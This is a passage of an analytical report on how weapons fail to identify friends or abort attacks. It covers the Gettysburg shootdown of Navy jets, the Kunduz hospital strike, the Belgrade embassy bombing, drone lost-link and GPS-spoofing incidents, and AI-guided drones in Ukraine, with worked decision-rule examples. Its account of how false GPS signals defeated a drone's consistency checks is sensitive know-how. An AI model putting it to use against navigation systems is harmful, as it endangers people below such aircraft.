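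In the Navy's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames a lack of joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and too little questioning of decisions aboard the cruiser. The Navy released the redacted 152-page investigation at the same time, and Marine Corps Times drew a timeline from it. The times are in Coordinated Universal Time (Zulu), so they fall on the evening of 21 December, when it was already the 22nd in the Red Sea.

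- **About 17:00.** The strike group launches air strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen.
- **About 18:00 to just after 21:00.** Link 16 is down. This is the radio data network over which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities.
- **Later that evening.** The Houthis respond sooner than expected. Commanders reassign some strike aircraft to hunt for incoming drones and missiles, which surprises Gettysburg's captain.
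- **Shortly before 23:25.** The aircraft return to the carrier. Observers on Gettysburg believe that all friendly aircraft have already landed, and the two F/A-18s appear on the cruiser's screens as "unknown".
- **23:25.** Gettysburg's crew fire the first missile. A lawyer on the strike group's staff notices friendly markings on a track that others have identified as a cruise missile. A voice on the radio says, "Stop shooting at us."
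- **23:26.** The crew fire the second missile, 92 seconds after the first according to WHRO (2025), a public broadcaster in Virginia.
- **Almost 23:30.** The battle watch captain, the officer supervising the watch, has still not ordered anyone to hold or cease fire.

The first aircraft was a tanker that had been refuelling other jets. Its two crew members at first assumed that the missile was chasing a drone, then saw it turn towards them. They ejected, and rescuers later recovered both from the sea. An unnamed source quoted by Fox News said they ejected about three seconds before impact.

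The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then another missile coming. They switched on their afterburners to outrun it and, Business Insider reports, made several mayday calls. The missile passed behind them. Gettysburg's crew also tracked and targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. The published accounts do not explain why. Someone may have recognised the aircraft, or the crew may have begun to doubt their whole tactical picture.

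People made the firing decisions on Gettysburg. The investigators held the captain responsible for both shots and called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", while acknowledging that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him. The case is therefore evidence about how identification fails, not about how an autonomous weapon chooses targets.

The voice warnings failed in the first steps between a commander deciding to stop a weapon and the weapon stopping. The battle watch captain gave no order for almost five minutes. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the crew ignored or did not hear other calls to cease fire. The Navy had a code word for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but commanders understood what was happening too late to use it. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter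 jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigators concluded that the admiral commanding the strike group should have prevented the second shot.

### What happened to the second missile

A crew can sometimes stop an anti-aircraft missile after launch. The usual versions of the SM-2 depend on their ship throughout the flight. The ship first sends steering corrections by radio, then near the end illuminates the target with a radar beam whose reflection the missile follows. If the crew realise their mistake in time, they can switch off the beam or order the missile to destroy itself.

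Press accounts differ on whether Gettysburg's crew stopped the second missile. The Durango Herald reported that the ship did. The Washington Times (2025) wrote that the missile "deactivated before impact", which leaves open whether anyone gave a command. The jet's crew described a missile that corrected its course towards them, burned out its motor, passed one or two aircraft lengths behind and exploded in the water. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) puts the miss at 100 feet.

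The motor burnout in the aircrew's account does not show that anyone had deactivated the missile, because a missile can coast to its target after its motor burns out. It could have missed because the jet accelerated, because someone on the ship cut off its guidance, or both. The public record does not establish who or what deactivated the missile, or how many seconds before impact.

If someone on Gettysburg did stop the missile, an abort after launch worked when every warning before launch had failed. But the jet's crew were already preparing to eject, so the abort can only just have worked. A fault can also prevent a hit. Business Insider reports that in February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired on an American Reaper drone, and a malfunction in the ship's radar system kept the missiles from reaching it.

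### Faulty equipment and unused information

Several of the systems that should have identified the jets were faulty or unavailable. The War Zone reports that Gettysburg's IFF system kept old data on the screen, did not display Mode 5 replies, and failed to match replies with the tracks in a network that combines radar data from several ships. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), a compilation of other reports, says that the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day, but the better-sourced accounts do not repeat that figure.

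Aircraft also report their own positions over Link 16, which gave the crew a second way to recognise friendly aircraft, but Gettysburg had repeatedly lost the connection in the preceding days and hours. The crew had also reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar while a helicopter landed, and the radar on the surveillance aircraft overhead was faulty. Together, these separate problems removed much of the protection that several independent sources would normally provide.

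Even so, the investigators found that the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. The jets were returning to their own carrier from a mission the strike group had planned. Gettysburg's officers had taken no part in that planning, and The Aviationist reports that the watch team did not understand when or how the aircraft would return. The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The lawyer had noticed the friendly markings, so evidence that the jets were not missiles was on a screen somewhere in the group while Gettysburg's crew were firing.

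A shift change made matters worse. As the jets returned, new operators took over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fight the ship. According to The Washington Times, they did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning. They saw unknown contacts, even though "multiple data points" indicated that these were friendly. Failing to tell the new shift about the malfunction was a human error, and arguably more serious than the malfunction itself. Had they known, the operators would have had good reason to discount the missing IFF replies.

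The Navy has worked on both kinds of problem. A senior officer told reporters that it had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system that Gettysburg and many other American warships use. The IFF problem turned out to affect other ships too. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives.

### What a missing reply is worth

A missing IFF reply makes it more likely that a contact is hostile, because missiles never reply and most friendly aircraft do. It would therefore go too far to draw a general rule from both cases that crews should treat a missing reply as a source of doubt and never as evidence of hostility. The strength of that evidence depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply.

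Suppose there are 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, roughly the ratio over Iraq. Suppose also that every missile and one friendly flight in 1,000 match the radar's criteria for a missile. These two rates are invented. For each missile, four friendly flights will then look like missiles. If a fraction q of those flights fail to reply to IFF, and IFF failures are unrelated to the flight path, the chance that a silent, missile-like contact is friendly is 4q/(4q + 1).

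| Friendly aircraft that fail to reply | How much silence raises the odds of a missile | Chance that the silent contact is friendly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 100 times | 4 percent |
| 20 percent | 5 times | 44 percent |
| All, because the interrogator is broken | Not at all | 80 percent |

The proposed lesson is right in the last row. A broken interrogator gets no reply from anyone, so the lack of a reply is no evidence either way, and the contact is probably friendly. Gettysburg's IFF was intermittent, which would put it above that row, but the watch behaved as if the system were reliable. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

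The strongest objection is that a crew that waits for certainty may lose the ship. Fortune (2024) noted that Houthi fire had sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide. According to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Station HYPO's commentary on the case, the strike group was under "Air Warning Red", an alert that requires the defending ships to engage anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

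Weighing the losses may not protect the aircraft either. In the worked example, an agent that aborted lost only the reward, but a warship that holds its fire may be destroyed. Suppose that losing the ship is 100 times as bad as losing a friendly aircraft, and that any missile it lets through will sink it. If it must fire now or not at all, an agent that weighs the losses will hold fire only when the contact is more than 99 percent likely to be friendly. It would therefore fire in every row of the table, even at a contact 80 percent likely to be friendly. A hard rule against firing on probable friends would spare that aircraft but put the ship at considerable risk.

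But a crew can usually wait briefly and check. Suppose that ten seconds are enough to identify the contact, and that if it is a missile, the delay raises its chance of getting through by 2 percentage points. Waiting then adds an expected loss of 100 × 0.02, or 2 units, if the contact is a missile, while firing at once loses 1 unit if it is friendly. Waiting is better when the chance that the contact is friendly exceeds two thirds, as it does only in the last row. If the delay adds only half a percentage point, the threshold falls to one third, and waiting is also better in the middle row. In the first row, firing at once is better in both cases.

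Much therefore depends on how dangerous a short delay is. The unnamed source quoted by Fox News said the tanker was about 10 miles from the carrier when the missile struck. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second would cover that distance in roughly a minute, so a ten-second check would have taken about a sixth of the time. That might be acceptable for a ship with several layers of defence, but it would be far riskier against a faster missile or one that appeared at closer range.

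In both cases, the inquiries found that the crews had time to wait or check. The Patriot crew had about a minute, and a delay would probably have changed the classification. On Gettysburg, 92 seconds passed between the two launches, long enough to radio the carrier and ask whether it still had aircraft in the air. Investigators have the advantage of hindsight, and a crew under attack cannot know that the next contact will be harmless. But that argument is much weaker for Gettysburg's second shot than for its first, because by then a friendly jet had exploded within sight of other aircrew, and people outside the cruiser had begun to realise what was happening.

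## A hospital on the no-strike list: Kunduz in 2015

Armed forces protect hospitals with a no-strike list, a register of places their crews may not attack, because a hospital has no transponder to answer a radio query. In October 2015 an American aircraft fired for half an hour on a trauma hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). The hospital had been on a no-strike list for almost a year.

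The fullest public account of the strike is U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), a redacted inquiry led by an American general from outside Afghanistan. It also describes how the no-strike list works. An authorized official designates a place as protected, and a team of "no strike managers" enters it in a database. US Central Command (CENTCOM) was responsible for the list covering Afghanistan. Planners can display the entries on a map and load them into an aircraft, and someone has to compare the aim point with them before a strike. A hospital can lose its legal protection if fighters attack from it, but the value of a mission never justifies striking one.

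Mistakes can enter at each of these stages. The coordinates may be wrong, for instance because someone converted them incorrectly. MSF reported its sites in latitude and longitude, while American crews use a military grid. The list may also be out of date. On 29 September 2015 MSF sent NATO's headquarters the positions of its four sites in and around Kunduz. The trauma centre was already on the list, but the other three did not appear on it until 23 October.

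A single pair of coordinates also does not show where a hospital ends, and hospitals are often large compounds. If the recorded point is the front gate, a shell aimed 150 metres away may hit a ward without matching the entry. Names can mislead too. One American database called the trauma centre "KONDOZ HOSPITAL (KONDOZ) SPINZAR", and the city also had a separate provincial hospital.

None of these errors caused the attack. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* confirms that MSF had supplied the right coordinates and that the database recorded them correctly. The crew did not know which building they were looking at.

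### How the crew chose the wrong building

The Taliban captured Kunduz on 28 September 2015. Two days later American and Afghan special forces fought their way back in and set up in a police compound. Headquarters approved their plans without checking the no-strike list, and the approval procedure did not require a check. By 3 October at least 35 people in different headquarters had received the trauma centre's coordinates by email.

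On the night of 2 October, Afghan troops were preparing to clear a compound belonging to Afghanistan's intelligence service, about 500 metres from the police compound. To support the Americans, an AC-130U, a gunship that circles its target and fires cannon from its side, took off 69 minutes early because the aircraft before it had run out of ammunition. The crew therefore missed their briefing and had no charts of protected sites, and the gunship's guidance systems lacked no-strike data for Kunduz.

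Staff at the air headquarters had emailed the hospital's position to the aircraft at 18:47. The message had not arrived when the aircraft's data link failed at 21:09. Nobody asked the crew to confirm that they had received it, and nobody read them the coordinates over the voice radio, which still worked. Investigators found that the email reached an officer's computer on 4 October, the day after the attack.

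Over Kunduz, the gunship moved to a more distant orbit to avoid an anti-aircraft threat, and its sensors became less accurate. When the ground controller, the soldier directing the aircraft, radioed the coordinates of the intelligence compound, the sensor pointed at an open field about 330 metres west of it. A sensor operator searched nearby and found a large walled compound, the hospital, some 300 metres from the field.

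The navigator asked whether this was the objective, and 15 seconds later the controller replied that it was. Neither the controller nor the ground commander could see either compound. They were relying on Afghan descriptions but did not tell the crew. When the navigator reported nine men in the compound, the controller answered that the Taliban held it and that the nine were therefore hostile.

The crew then nearly discovered the mistake. When the gunship moved back over the city, the sensor operator pointed his camera at the coordinates again, and this time it showed the real target. He told the crew he wanted to be "100% sure" of the compound before they declared anyone hostile. But the navigator told the controller only about the open field and asked for a better description.

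The controller described an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side, while the only vehicle gate at the intelligence compound, the intended target, was on the south, so the description fitted the hospital better. One crew member wrote afterwards that they had known "with 100% certainty" that they were looking at the objective.

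The ground commander said he authorised the strike because he believed the Afghan convoy was under fire close to its target. The convoy was about 9 kilometres away. At 02:07 the gunship's electronic warfare officer radioed the coordinates of the aim point to headquarters, which had the no-strike list. The message reported the attack but did not ask for approval, and nobody at headquarters acknowledged it or plotted the position. The controller had already cleared the crew to fire. They had been watching the hospital for 68 minutes, and they fired within a minute of the message.

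The condition for an abort was met from the first shot, so this was a missed abort as this report uses the term. The target's coordinates were in the aircraft and the no-strike list was on the ground. In the last minute before firing, the only link between them was a radio message giving the coordinates, which nobody plotted.

The crew also broke rules that did not depend on the no-strike list. Their rules of engagement let them fire in defence of friendly forces only against an identified threat, but they had seen people walking and sitting, with no visible weapons. The investigators concluded that neither the hospital nor the intelligence compound was a reasonable target on that evidence. Mistaking the hospital for the compound therefore explains only part of the failure, because the rules should have stopped the attack even if the gunship had been over the right building.

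### The calls to stop

MSF staff began telephoning American officers at 02:19, 11 minutes after the first shot. Headquarters radioed the gunship to ask whether it was affecting the "Kunduz Trauma Center to the south". The crew said no, because all their fire was hitting the T-shaped building in the target compound. They did not know that this building was the trauma centre.

The U.S. Forces-Afghanistan report gives two times for when headquarters understood what was happening. One passage puts it at 02:25. Another describes an officer who rang MSF back to confirm the position, returned to the operations centre at 02:33 and announced, "You're hitting the Trauma Center." Headquarters then called the ground commander instead of ordering the gunship to stop directly. He told his controller, who radioed the aircraft at 02:38. Headquarters therefore took either 6 minutes to recognise the mistake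 and another 13 to get an order to the crew, or 14 minutes and another 5, depending on which time is right.

That order may not have ended the firing. In the detailed narrative, the last shot came at 02:37, a minute before the order, but in other passages the crew fired until 02:38. One round remained in an overheated gun. Someone whose name is redacted authorised the crew to fire it at the same target, then called "cease fire" before they did.

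The gunship fired 211 rounds. If it fired at an even rate, about 130 of them came after MSF's first call. The attack lasted long enough that a faster response could have saved lives, but a call made after the attack began would come too late to stop a munition that dives once and explodes.

### Where the American and MSF accounts differ

MSF (2015) published an initial internal review a month after the attack, drawing on staff interviews, satellite images, emails and phone records. MSF said the attack lasted about an hour, while the American investigators said it lasted 30 minutes and 8 seconds. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan reported that firing continued for 30 minutes after MSF first raised the alarm, while the Americans reported 19 minutes.

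The American figure comes from the gunship's recordings, which are better evidence of when its guns fired than the memories of people in a burning building. Oxygen tanks and medical chemicals fed the fire, so the danger inside outlasted the shooting. But outsiders cannot check the recordings, and censors removed many of the times from the published transcript.

The two sides also disagreed about intent. Christopher Stokes, MSF's general director, said the attack looked from inside the hospital as though its purpose was "to kill and destroy". He acknowledged that MSF did not know what the crew had seen or what had happened in the chain of command. The investigators concluded that neither the crew nor the ground force knew they were attacking a hospital, and the crew's recorded discussion of gates and coordinates supports that conclusion. The American commander in Afghanistan accepted that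 some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but did not consider an unintentional attack a war crime.

In a letter that MSF (2015) released with the review, its international president, Joanne Liu, wrote that the gunship had shot people fleeing the building. According to the American findings, the crew fired for 30 minutes at people they had not identified as a threat, which is compatible with Liu's account.

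The death toll rose as MSF identified more victims. The American report gives at least 30 dead and 37 wounded, while MSF later counted 42 dead, including 14 of its staff. CENTCOM relied mainly on MSF for these figures and did not verify them independently.

CENTCOM stressed that the hospital had no red cross or red crescent that the crew could readily see at night. But the building was well lit, and staff had put two MSF flags on the roof that afternoon. The investigators thought a recognised symbol might have prevented the attack. A weapon programmed to abort when it detects such a symbol would need a sensor that can pick one out in the dark, and painted markings may not show up in infrared.

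### What a machine would have done

Suppose an autonomous gunship had carried the correct no-strike list and made the same sensor error. Whether it spared the hospital would depend on which position it checked against the list. The coordinates it received from the ground were those of the intelligence compound, not the hospital. If it checked only those, it could have passed the check, searched for a building that fitted the description, and fired on the hospital without breaking its rule. If it checked where its guns were pointing just before it fired, it would have found the hospital on the list and stopped, because by then it would have been overhead with its sensors pointing accurately.

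An earlier check against the no-strike list might have missed the hospital, because from the distant orbit the sensor pointed about 330 metres west of where it should have. If the same error applied in reverse, a machine looking at the hospital would have calculated a position 330 metres east of it and found nothing listed there.

Designers can allow for such errors by drawing a no-fire zone around each site. The two compounds were about 440 metres apart, based on the distances and bearings in the American report. A zone with a radius of 350 metres would have covered the sensor error and still permitted an attack on the intelligence compound. But each zone of that size covers almost 0.4 square kilometres, so in a city with 50 listed sites, the zones could put up to 19 square kilometres out of bounds.

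The real gunship had no list data for Kunduz. A program that took an empty list to mean no protected sites were nearby would have fired. That is a command rule, since the weapon continues unless the list shows a protected site nearby. Under a permission rule, the guns would stay locked until the weapon had a current list for the area or headquarters had checked the aim point and replied. Because the gunship had no list, it could not have fired without a reply to its 02:07 message.

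The risk of that rule would have fallen on the troops in the police compound. They had been fighting for days, and American aircraft had carried out 22 strikes in and around the city between 29 September and the evening of 2 October. If a lost email had locked a gunship's guns, the troops could have been left without support in the next attack. On this occasion, however, waiting would have done little harm. The investigators found that the target was not urgent, the gunship had recently refuelled, and the convoy was still far away.

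A machine would have looked up the coordinates, but it might have had no equivalent of the sensor operator's doubts. A program that only picks the building that best fits a description would have chosen the hospital, and nothing would have triggered a query about the other compound.

### Would a graded penalty have helped?

Designers could replace the fixed zone with a penalty that grows as the weapon's aim point approaches a listed site. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 100 at the hospital and falls steadily to zero at 500 metres. The weapon would attack if the mission were worth more than the penalty at the position it had calculated.

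| What the weapon is aiming at | Calculated distance from the hospital | Penalty | Mission worth 20 | Mission worth 50 | Hard zone of 350 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, accurate sensor | 0 m | 100 | Abort | Abort | Abort |
| Hospital, sensor 330 m off | 330 m | 34 | Abort | Attack | Abort |
| Intelligence compound, accurate sensor | 440 m | 12 | Attack | Attack | Attack |

The graded penalty works as well as the hard zone for the less valuable mission, but for the more valuable one it allows the attack on the hospital from the distant orbit. If somebody set the mission's value above 100, the agent would attack the hospital even with an accurate sensor and a correct list. The commander at Kunduz said he believed that his Afghan partners were under fire. He was wrong, and that kind of belief raises a mission's value. Like the fixed zone, the graded penalty would have done nothing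 in an aircraft with no list on board.

A penalty is useful because it needs no sharp boundary. Outside a hard zone, a moderate penalty could make the weapon request confirmation before attacking a target 400 metres from a hospital, without forbidding the attack.

Weighing the evidence could have helped more than weighing the penalty for a mistake. After the gunship moved overhead, the coordinates pointed to the intelligence compound, but the description of the gate pointed to the hospital. If the coordinates favoured the intelligence compound by 20 to 1, the gate favoured the hospital by 10 to 1, and the two clues were independent, together they would favour the intelligence compound by 2 to 1. There would then be only a one-in-three chance that the hospital, which the crew were watching, was their objective. An agent that weighed both clues would have had good reason to ask again. The crew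 relied on the description of the gate, and an agent as certain as they were would have believed it was attacking the right place however high the penalty for a mistake.

### The embassy in Belgrade

At Kunduz, checking the aim point against the no-strike list would have worked because the list was correct. The same check would have failed in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, when an American bomber in NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia struck the Chinese embassy and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had proposed the target, believing it to be the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that July that officers had used an unsound method to locate the headquarters from street addresses. The databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. China rejected the explanation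 that the bombing was a mistake.

The bomber hit the building at the coordinates its crew had been given, so better sensors would not have helped. A machine that compared its aim point with the database would have found no embassy listed there and continued. A hard zone or a graded penalty would have protected the embassy's old address.

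## Drones with lost or false signals, from 2010 to Ukraine

When the gunship over Kunduz lost its data link, its crew could still fly it and talk to headquarters by radio. A drone has nobody on board, so its designers must decide in advance what it will do when it loses contact with its operator. Engineers call this a lost link, and the programmed response a lost-link procedure.

### What a drone does when its link fails

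According to *UAS Contingency Management*, a NASA study by Fern, Rorie and Shively, most drones that lose contact with their operator fly back to base along a programmed path, because the operator can regain contact there by direct radio. Others circle, land or continue the mission. A US Air Force plan for the Shadow, a small reconnaissance drone, sends the aircraft to a set point where it can circle until contact returns, or ditch.

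| Procedure | What the drone needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Its own position and a safe route home | The route crosses airspace that the drone may not enter |
| Circle and wait | Its own position and enough fuel | The fuel runs out before contact returns |
| Land or ditch | Its own position and an empty site | People have moved onto the site |
| Continue | Its own position and a mission the commander still wants | The commander has changed his mind |

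A weapon that returns when it loses its signal in effect follows a permission rule, and one that continues follows a command rule. All four procedures depend on the drone's position, which usually comes from satellite navigation. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, told Congress that this is because GPS, the American satellite system, works in all weather and its errors do not build up over time (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Using Unmanned Aerial Systems Within the Homeland*, 2012).

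A drone's inertial sensors, which measure its acceleration and rotation, need no outside signal, but their errors build up. If the measured acceleration is wrong by a constant amount a, the calculated position will be wrong by ½at² after t seconds. An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, makes the calculated position wrong by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. The position error would exceed the 350-metre margin of the no-fire zone imagined for Kunduz in less than four and a half minutes.

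An enemy who jams both the radio link and the satellite signals can therefore disable the drone's safety procedure when the drone needs it. Jamming satellite navigation alone can also be dangerous. Scientific American describes how operators in South Korea lost control of a 150-kilogram reconnaissance drone in May 2012. It crashed into its control station, killing an engineer and wounding two operators. North Korean GPS jamming most likely started the chain of events, but the operators also made mistakes.

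Drone makers and operators program different procedures for a lost link, which makes a drone's behaviour harder for air traffic controllers to predict, according to George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*. Fern and colleagues tested how much the choice of procedure mattered by having twelve retired controllers manage simulated traffic over Southern California while a drone lost its link. Depending on the trial, the drone turned back after one minute, turned back after eight minutes, or kept to its course. None of these procedures significantly changed the controllers' workload or how often aircraft came too close together, but with only twelve controllers, the experiment could have missed a small effect. More importantly, it did not test what happens when a drone fails to carry out its procedure correctly.

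### The Fire Scout near Washington

The Fire Scout is a US Navy helicopter drone that weighs up to 3,150 pounds, according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. Cavas (2010), in *Fire Scout to resume flying at Yuma*, reports that on 2 August 2010 operators lost their control link to one about 75 minutes into a test flight from Webster Field in southern Maryland. The helicopter should have flown back to base by itself, but it flew about 23 miles north-north-west and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. Engineers regained contact by moving to another ground control station, then ordered it back to Webster Field, where it landed undamaged.

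Reports differ slightly on the figures. FlightGlobal (2010) gives the distance as 20 nautical miles, which equals 23 ordinary miles, but converts it to 32 kilometres instead of 37. A Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* said that the controllers brought the helicopter back about 20 minutes after losing contact, and that it was about 40 miles from Washington. Security Magazine gives half an hour. A helicopter can easily cover 23 miles in either time, so the distance does not show which is correct. Covering 23 miles in 20 minutes implies a speed of 69 miles an hour, at which the Fire Scout would have needed about another 35 minutes to reach the city.

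According to CBS News' *Errant Drone near D.C. almost Shot Down*, Admiral James Winnefeld, who was responsible for the air defence of Washington, discussed with his staff whether to let the helicopter run out of fuel and hope it came down in a field, or to shoot it down and risk hitting people below. Winnefeld said that fighters were about to take off when the Navy regained control.

The Navy blamed a software anomaly. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), which drew on reporting by Aviation Week, reported that a command had apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link procedure, and that the software then abandoned the procedure. If so, the software probably treated one message as proof that the link was working again. A timer that restarted after each message would still have started the procedure once the link had been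 silent for long enough.

An earlier Fire Scout had passed a test of the same procedure at the same airfield. *Fire Scout UAV Performs Lost Comms Autonomous Recovery And Shutdown* (Space War, 2003) reports that engineers shut off the aircraft's communications link that June, and it returned, landed and switched itself off. But a failing link often cuts in and out, so a test that cuts it completely would not expose a fault that only a stray message triggers.

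The Navy said this was the first such incident in more than 1,000 flight hours. But flight hours are a poor measure of an abort rule's reliability, because the rule matters only when its trigger occurs. If the Fire Scouts had lost their links ten times in those hours, the procedure would have failed one time in ten.

How often a link fails also depends on what counts as a failure. Breaking Defense (2011) reports a dispute between the Navy and a Pentagon tester over whether a five-minute loss of the data link made a five-hour Fire Scout mission incomplete. The admiral in charge rejected that standard, which seems reasonable for a surveillance flight, since five minutes is less than 2 percent of the mission. But the same gap would have ended an attack by an armed drone under a strict permission rule.

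The Fire Scout's transponder still transmitted a code for lost contact, so air traffic controllers could keep other aircraft away. The Register also mentions an armed American Reaper drone over Afghanistan that failed to follow its safety procedures. When its operators could not regain control, an American fighter shot it down before it could cross the border. This last resort may work for a large, slow aircraft, but it would hardly work for a small munition minutes from its target.

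### False satellite signals over New Mexico

The Fire Scout's operators knew they had lost contact, but a drone that receives false navigation signals may show no fault. In June 2012 Humphreys and his students tested this danger at White Sands, a military range in New Mexico, with the agreement of the US Department of Homeland Security.

WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), an account by a university wireless research group, describes a test on a Hornet Mini, a small helicopter drone that cost about $80,000 and that police forces were using. The drone hovered 50 feet above the ground while the lab's team broadcast false GPS signals from a hilltop about half a mile away. The signals indicated that the drone was climbing, so its autopilot flew it downwards. A safety pilot took over about 10 feet above the ground and prevented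 a crash.

The GPS receiver had a standard safeguard that discards any satellite signal inconsistent with the others. It did not help because the false signals agreed with one another. Shared failures defeat voting detectors in a similar way.

The drone also had an altimeter, and its navigation software combined the readings from its different sensors. Such software usually weights each reading by how accurate the designers expect it to be. Suppose, with invented figures, that they expect typical errors of 2 metres in the satellite height and 4 metres in the altimeter height. The standard method weights each reading by one divided by the square of its expected error, so the satellite height gets four times the weight of the altimeter height. If false signals make the satellite height 10 metres too high and the altimeter is correct, the combined estimate will be 8 metres too high, and the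 autopilot will make the drone descend to correct it. The method is sound only when nobody has tampered with the satellite signals.

Designers could add a hard rule that makes the drone stop using the satellite height when it differs too much from the altimeter reading. A 5-metre limit would catch the 10-metre error, but if ordinary errors are independent and follow a bell curve, it would also reject about one in four genuine readings. A 15-metre limit would reject fewer than one in 1,000, but would miss the 10-metre error.

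Humphreys concluded that an attacker could hijack a fairly sophisticated civilian drone in this way. He testified that most people, and even most hackers, could not build the equipment, but that building it was getting easier. He recommended that non-recreational civilian drones of more than 18 pounds have navigation systems that resist spoofing, and that the government fund a way to authenticate civilian GPS signals. He also warned that no defence would be perfect.

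The test was narrower than some headlines suggested, because the drone was hovering and the team controlled it only briefly. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) says the team planned to try a moving drone from 10 kilometres away the following year. In sUAS News' *Adaptive Flight works with University of Texas for GPS spoofing tests* (2012), the manufacturer, Adaptive Flight, pointed out that the drone had a mode for flying without GPS, which the team had switched off to test a drone that relied on GPS. The company had an interest in defending its product, but the point is fair, because the test does not show whether the drone would have resisted the false signals with that mode on.

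### The dispute over the RQ-170

The Texas team had become interested in spoofing drones after the CIA lost an RQ-170, a secret stealth drone, over Iran in December 2011. Iranian state television soon showed the drone almost intact, and an Iranian engineer said that he and his colleagues had captured it by sending it false GPS signals.

Humphreys did not find the claim credible, because the drone probably had access to encrypted military GPS signals, which are far harder to forge than civilian ones. Fox News reported that he later told Congress encryption protected military drones from this attack. The University of Texas wrote that the case had "underscored — but not proven" the danger. According to WNCG, neither the CIA nor the Pentagon had explained the loss by July 2012.

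The condition of the aircraft does not settle the dispute. A drone could come down nearly intact because false signals guided it to a landing, because its own lost-link procedure landed it in the wrong place, or because a fault made it glide down. Fern and colleagues mention the RQ-170 and the Fire Scout as cases in which a drone did not follow its lost-link procedure as its crew expected. Encryption would not have prevented jamming. Iran's claim remains unproven, and Iran had a reason to exaggerate its skill, while the United States had a reason to say little about a secret aircraft.

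### Why jamming encourages autonomy in Ukraine

Jamming is now routine in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent reported on 3 July 2025 that Russia had launched 52 drones in its latest attack. Ukraine's air force said its defences shot down 22 of them and jammed 18, or about a third of those launched. These are one side's figures for a single attack, but they show why both armies want drones that can work without outside signals.

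Both armies began by automating the last stage of an attack. An operator chooses the target on a video screen, and the drone's software then follows it even if the link fails. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026) and Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), which both summarize New York Times reporting, describe drones that can finish an attack this way. The drone's lost-link procedure is in effect to continue, though a person saw the target shortly before. If children run into the street after the link fails, the operator cannot stop the drone.

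In newer systems, the software also chooses the target. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that AI-guided drones in Ukraine were increasingly able to choose targets when Russian jamming prevented human control. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an earlier case near Bakhmut in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks this was probably the first time such drones had killed people.

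Jamming can make even mediocre targeting software worth using. Suppose, with invented figures, that a piloted drone hits its target in 60 percent of flights when its radio link holds and in none when it fails, while an autonomous drone hits in 30 percent of flights with or without a link. If jamming breaks 70 percent of the links, the piloted drone hits in only 18 percent of flights, fewer than the autonomous one. An army that cares only about hits should switch to autonomous drones once jamming breaks more than half the links. It would switch at the same point even if the software also struck the wrong object in 10 percent of flights, because this calculation counts only hits on the target.

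Besides jamming, another reason for autonomy is that drone pilots have become important targets. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week. The scale of drone warfare is a third reason. Ukrainian officials credited drones with more than 80 percent of the enemy targets destroyed by the end of 2025, and Ukraine set aside $2.8 billion that year to buy millions of them. Even so, The Cipher Brief's 2026 article describes full autonomy as rare. Most systems still had an operator and used autonomy to navigate through jamming, avoid collisions or guide the drone in the final approach.

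### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. They were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The most detailed account is *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report based on interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team. The interviewees said people had programmed the drone, a Molniya, to fly to a particular petrol station and pick its exact target there by itself. It hit a wall on the way in and exploded.

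The evidence is better for some parts of this account than for others.

| Claim | Basis | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| The drones carried Nvidia minicomputers | Reporters photographed the modules inside two other drones, and Nvidia identified them as its Jetson Orin | Outside confirmation, but only for those two drones |
| The drone had no link to an operator | Investigators found no antennas on the drones, and the group of about six was sending no radio signals | Findings by Ukrainian investigators and officials |
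| It steered by landmarks | The module held images of the terrain | Ukrainian examination of unencrypted data |
| Its software could recognise and attack propane tanks | Experts examined the code | Ukrainian examination |
| It was heading for the propane tanks when it crashed | Its destination and its training | An inference, which Kramer gives as "most likely" |

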